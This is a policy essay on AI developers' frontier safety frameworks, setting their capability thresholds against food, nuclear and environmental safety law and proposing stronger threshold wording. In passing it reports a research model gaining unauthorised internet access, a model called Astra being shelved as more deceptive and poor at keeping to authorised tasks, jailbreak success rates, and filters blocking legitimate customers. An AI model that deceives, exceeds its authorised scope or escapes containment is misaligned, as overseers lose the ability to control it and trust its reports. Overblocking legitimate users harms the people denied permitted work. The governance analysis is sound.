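Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company cited a 186-page risk report in support. This was consistent with Anthropic's new policy, under which it assesses the risk and decides for itself whether to continue.

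### A second pause and a shelved release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company soon paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The cause was a containment failure rather than the discovery of a new ability, so the decision came from the company's judgement about an incident. OpenAI afterwards ran its most advanced training without live internet access and built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

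During the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. This rule would not depend on a model having any particular ability. OpenAI hopes the documentation will eventually amount to a safety case like those in the nuclear and aviation industries, but it doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

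On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

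The reported problem was the model's behaviour, not its capabilities. The 2025 framework has no threshold for deception, but it requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with dangerous cybersecurity abilities. A developer can support its case for those safeguards by showing that a model rarely deceives people. The test results were therefore relevant under the framework, but OpenAI had to judge how much deception was too much, and its judgement was stricter than any written threshold required.

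### What governments have added

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised governments that they would define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, which it may define by a model's capabilities or by estimates of risk. Anthropic has decided not to follow its strictest recommendations if it would be acting by itself. That is hard to reconcile with the promise, unless the company would consider the remaining risk tolerable.

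The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it, as all three companies have, must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. Developers still choose the criteria, but the European Commission can challenge their assessments.

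Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce the risk, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could order training pauses like those OpenAI chose.

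California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's own definition sets a much higher threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

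SB 53 does not say when a developer must stop, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI does so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The law may therefore not cover commitments that appear only in the companies' best-known policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and California may find those commitments harder to enforce.

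## What does safety law suggest for thresholds meant to be non-negotiable?

Absolute rules in safety law were seldom openly repealed. More often officials kept the wording, but nobody made the finding that would trigger the rule, the tests changed, or the agency decided that the case before it fell outside the text. Capability thresholds have similar weak points. Drafters can fix most of them, though each fix has a drawback.

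### A hazard that nobody has to find

Red No. 3 stayed in American food for decades because the Delaney Clause depended on a finding that the FDA had no deadline to make. A threshold that applies once a company "determines" that a model has a dangerous ability has the same gap. Companies are often unsure whether a model has such an ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

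Anthropic has explained why such doubt persists. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could reveal more, but more powerful models are available before the trials end.

A drafter can reverse the default, so that safeguards apply to every new model until the developer shows that it is below the threshold. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model was dangerous. The drawback is false alarms, in which safeguards restrict models or uses that are not dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after that decision, and despite a well-resourced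 randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Meanwhile, its filters had sometimes blocked legitimate customers.

### New tests under an old rule

Better chemistry made the Delaney Clause stricter without any change to its text. AI thresholds can become stricter or looser in a similar way. A new technique for drawing out a model's abilities can push an unchanged model over a threshold, while a moving baseline can let more dangerous models stay under it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers now assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Suppose a company may release any model whose risk is no more than 10 percent above that of the most dangerous model already on sale. Each release can then become the baseline for the next. Ten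 releases that each add the full 10 percent would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level without breaking the rule.

Tying the baseline to a date prevents this, as OpenAI did when it compared its models with the tools available in 2021. The rule can also name the test, but a named test becomes outdated. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for measuring a model's autonomy, and said the new ones gave a stronger assessment. That may be true, but Anthropic chose the new tasks for testing its own model. A rule can allow substitutes if an outsider approves them and the developer runs the old and new tests on the same model, though this adds work before a launch.

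### Consequences too severe to use

The EPA regulated few toxic air pollutants before 1990, partly because it feared having to shut down whole industries. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy. GovAI explained that if a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Karnofsky wrote that these requirements were damaging Anthropic's risk assessment, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

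Consequences that increase in steps reduce the temptation to explain away a doubtful test result. If declaring a threshold crossed costs $5 billion at once, explaining away a doubtful result can save $5 billion. If the same cost is split into five equal steps, explaining away a doubtful result at any one step saves only $1 billion. Disclosure is the obvious first step. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about threshold design. Most agreed that companies should make a breach public and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else companies should do.

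The drawback is that a developer may never go beyond the early steps, and mild consequences give it less reason to prepare. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous biological content. Karnofsky concluded that this kind of pressure works when the target is ambitious but achievable. He saw no plausible way to achieve in time the security that the higher levels seemed to require without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. A duty to halt is therefore more credible if the developer has a realistic way to end the halt.

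### Exceptions that nobody grants

The FDA allowed lead acetate to stay in hair dye by ruling that feeding studies were not "appropriate" tests for it. Because this was formally an interpretation, no one had to take responsibility for making an exception. OpenAI's duty to "halt further development" was similarly open to interpretation when the company continued some work on Astra.

A written escape clause can specify who may grant an exception, what they must find first, and when the exception expires. The Endangered Species Act sets demanding conditions of this kind, and its committee approved only two exemptions before 2026. But if a clause offers more than one way to get an exception, it is only as strict as the easiest, and in 2026 the defence secretary bypassed the Act's conditions by invoking national security.

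Anthropic's old policy had a competitor clause, which let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. GovAI pointed out that using this clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if it was adding a lot. Someone other than the company invoking such a clause should therefore estimate the risk, though this requires giving outsiders access to confidential models and slows decisions in an emergency.

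### A floor that its owner can redefine

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not weigh "adequate protection" against cost, but it decides what the phrase means. AI developers have even more freedom. Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In February 2026, two weeks after saying that this ability was becoming hard to rule out, the company removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. It no longer promises to develop the affirmative case, and it broke no rule by dropping that promise because it was free to change its own policy.

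Numbers make a redefinition easier to notice, but only if the rule also specifies how to measure them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found Anthropic's earlier definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress quite precise, but criticized the company for not indicating how it would measure the acceleration. Precise thresholds also encourage developers to train models to stay just under them. A waiting period that keeps amendments from applying to models already in training prevents a company from moving a threshold when it sees a result it dislikes. The drawback is that the company must keep the threshold for a while even if everybody agrees it is wrong.

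### Nothing to do below the limit

Without ALARA, a US nuclear plant within the dose limits would have no duty to reduce doses further. A capability threshold can likewise leave the developer of a model just below it with no duty to reduce risk further. Koessler and colleagues wrote that other industries usually solve this problem by requiring ALARP below the ceiling, as Britain's three bands of risk do. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended ALARP for high-risk AI systems as a "third way" between the European Commission's proposal to reduce risk "as far as possible" and the European Parliament's version, "as far as technically feasible".

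*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies ALARP even to a model with a negligible chance of ending humanity, where the severity appears infinite. ALARP is supposed to tell the developer when it has done enough, but if the loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk. If analysts choose a finite value instead, the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows. For example, if they value a catastrophe at $10 trillion and use a disproportion factor of 10, a one-in-a-million chance would oblige the developer to spend up to $100 million to remove the risk, and a one-in-1,000 chance up to $100 billion.

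ALARP is more useful for common harms such as fraud, where developers can count attempts and losses. Catastrophes would have a separate ceiling. Even for common harms, ALARP can become the kind of ratchet that Fingleton described in the British nuclear industry.

### What helped rules last

The Delaney Clause survived in court because its text was clear enough for judges to enforce even when they thought the result unwise. Campaigners could petition the FDA and sue it. Only Congress could change the clause, so the exemptions for saccharin and pesticides required public votes in Congress. The national air limits have probably lasted partly because states can consider cost when deciding how to meet them.

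AI developers' frameworks have few of these protections. They give outsiders no right to demand a ruling that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's change log lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, all adopted by the company itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but the trust still cannot veto an amendment.

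The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that authorities should be able to enforce them. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and acknowledged that their questions may have implied that thresholds were.

### A sample threshold, rewritten

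Here is an invented threshold in a weak form: "If we determine that a model gives significant help in making biological weapons, we will pause its development until adequate safeguards are in place." The table gives a stronger version, also invented.

| Subject | Stronger wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every new flagship model counts as over the threshold unless an approved outside laboratory shows that it raises novices' success at a harmless substitute task by less than ten percentage points. | The developer gains nothing by delaying a finding. |
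| Measurement | Novices in the comparison group use the tools available on 1 January 2024. The laboratory may adopt a new task only after running both tasks on the same model. | Rivals' releases and new tests cannot quietly move the line. |
| Consequence | The developer restricts access to vetted users at once. It may release the model publicly only after outside testers approve the safeguards, and it stops further training if they have not done so within 90 days. | The first step is cheap enough to take while in doubt. |
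| Exceptions | Only a safety council whose members have no stake in the developer may grant one. It lasts 90 days, and the council publishes its reasons and conditions. | Named people must answer for the decision. |
| Amendments | The council must consent, and no change applies to a model already in training. | The developer cannot change the rule to suit a result. |
| Models below the threshold | The developer adopts every further safeguard unless it shows that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. | Passing the test does not end the duty to improve. |
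| Outside evidence | Anyone may submit evidence that a model is over the threshold, and the council replies publicly within 30 days. | Critics can force a decision. |

The new trigger would be the most expensive change. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed with the old tools. If the group using the model does no better, a trial with about 50 people in each group can show with 95 percent confidence that the gain is below ten percentage points. Each group needs about 240 people if 15 percent succeed with the model, and about 6,600 if 19 percent do. Models that give no help could therefore pass with a fairly small trial, but one that raised success by nine points would almost never pass. In practice the effective threshold would be well below ten points, so a drafter who wanted it at ten would have to accept weaker proof.

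### Who makes the rules, and whom they bind

Better drafting cannot fix everything, because an AI developer may write, apply and obey its own rule. Under food law, Congress writes the rule, the FDA applies it and the baker obeys it. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The safety council in the sample threshold has the same weakness, because a company that created it voluntarily could abolish it.

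Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, objected more broadly that developers that set their own thresholds have taken over a public decision about how many deaths are acceptable, and have replaced established safety engineering with vaguer tests of ability. They drew on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and who thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with estimating the risk. Their paper is mainly about military AI, where armed forces already have safety standards that a developer could follow. General-purpose chatbots have no equivalent standards, but that doesn't give their makers any better claim to decide what risk the public should bear.

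The other difference is competition. The ban on Red No. 3 binds all American candy makers, so none of them loses customers to domestic rivals by obeying it. A developer that obeys its own threshold may fall behind its rivals. GovAI saw three options for Anthropic: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. It preferred the last, but added that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

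A national law would still leave foreign rivals free to proceed, so some researchers look to treaties instead of product safety law. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of AI "red lines" to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of managing them. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, a red line meant an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, which is stricter than most capability thresholds. A treaty on AI red lines would be hard to police. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Many stressed that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and some suggested controlling advanced chips instead.

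### Choosing a limit and measuring against it

Regulators have often improved safety rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, but an AI disaster might be unprecedented and irreversible. That possibility strengthens the case for a firm ceiling but makes it harder to calculate one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper from an association of AI developers, argued that aviation regulators can set numerical risk limits because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, so the forum considered capability thresholds an effective compromise for now.

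Nuclear and aviation specialists discussed the same problem with AI researchers at the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Starr's work supports them on one point, since he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power without a long record of reactor accidents. His limit was about 100 deaths a year per million people, or one in 10,000, which is also the HSE's upper limit for the public. He chose it because people already accept that much risk in routine living. Governments could choose a ceiling for AI on similar grounds. The forum's objection applies to the next step, finding out whether a particular model is below the ceiling.

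Tests of ability alone do not measure risk, which also depends on how many people try to cause harm, what else they need, and how well the safeguards work. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a scale engineers use to rate safety systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems at the lowest level fail between 1 and 10 percent of the time, and those at the highest level less than 0.01 percent. OpenAI's Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it, which would put its refusals at the lowest level. That comparison is generous, because a person can keep rephrasing a request. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI's other protections would stop some of those attempts, so the refusal rate alone does not measure the risk either.

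Researchers have still borrowed ideas from other industries. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes proposals to adapt risk assessment methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. The works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review recommended a single outside regulator, liability rules like those for nuclear operators, and systems for reporting accidents and near misses. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below preset limits. Hatz argued that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI.

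The nuclear rules are changing, partly because of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argued that AI companies' claims that they urgently need electricity had put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. If so, the AI industry is helping to weaken one of the main systems that researchers want it to copy.

### Which parts should stay revisable

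Karnofsky thinks rigid promises are dangerous when nobody can predict what will matter. A company may spend years meeting a requirement that does little for safety, or follow its letter and ignore its purpose. GovAI agreed that the frameworks must evolve and that the industry should not settle too early on one approach. The case of Red No. 3 supports their view, since the Delaney Clause did not let regulators consider what scientists had since learned about rats.

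Another reader of Karnofsky's post replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the promise to pause. Drafters could use this distinction. Research can show that a test is unreliable or that a safeguard doesn't work, so the parts of a policy that deal with tests and safeguards should be easy to update with an outside evaluator's approval. But research cannot determine how much risk the public should bear, or whether a developer should stop when its rivals have not, so the parts that settle those questions should change rarely, and only with the consent of a separate body. Anthropic changed both kinds of provision at once in its February 2026 rewrite. It gave a scientific reason for revising a threshold, the ambiguity of its tests, and a non-scientific one, the behaviour of its competitors.

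A developer could also state in advance what evidence would justify loosening a threshold, as Arthur Flemming did for the Delaney Clause in 1960. Such a statement is easier to trust if the developer makes it before having a model that would benefit from a looser threshold.
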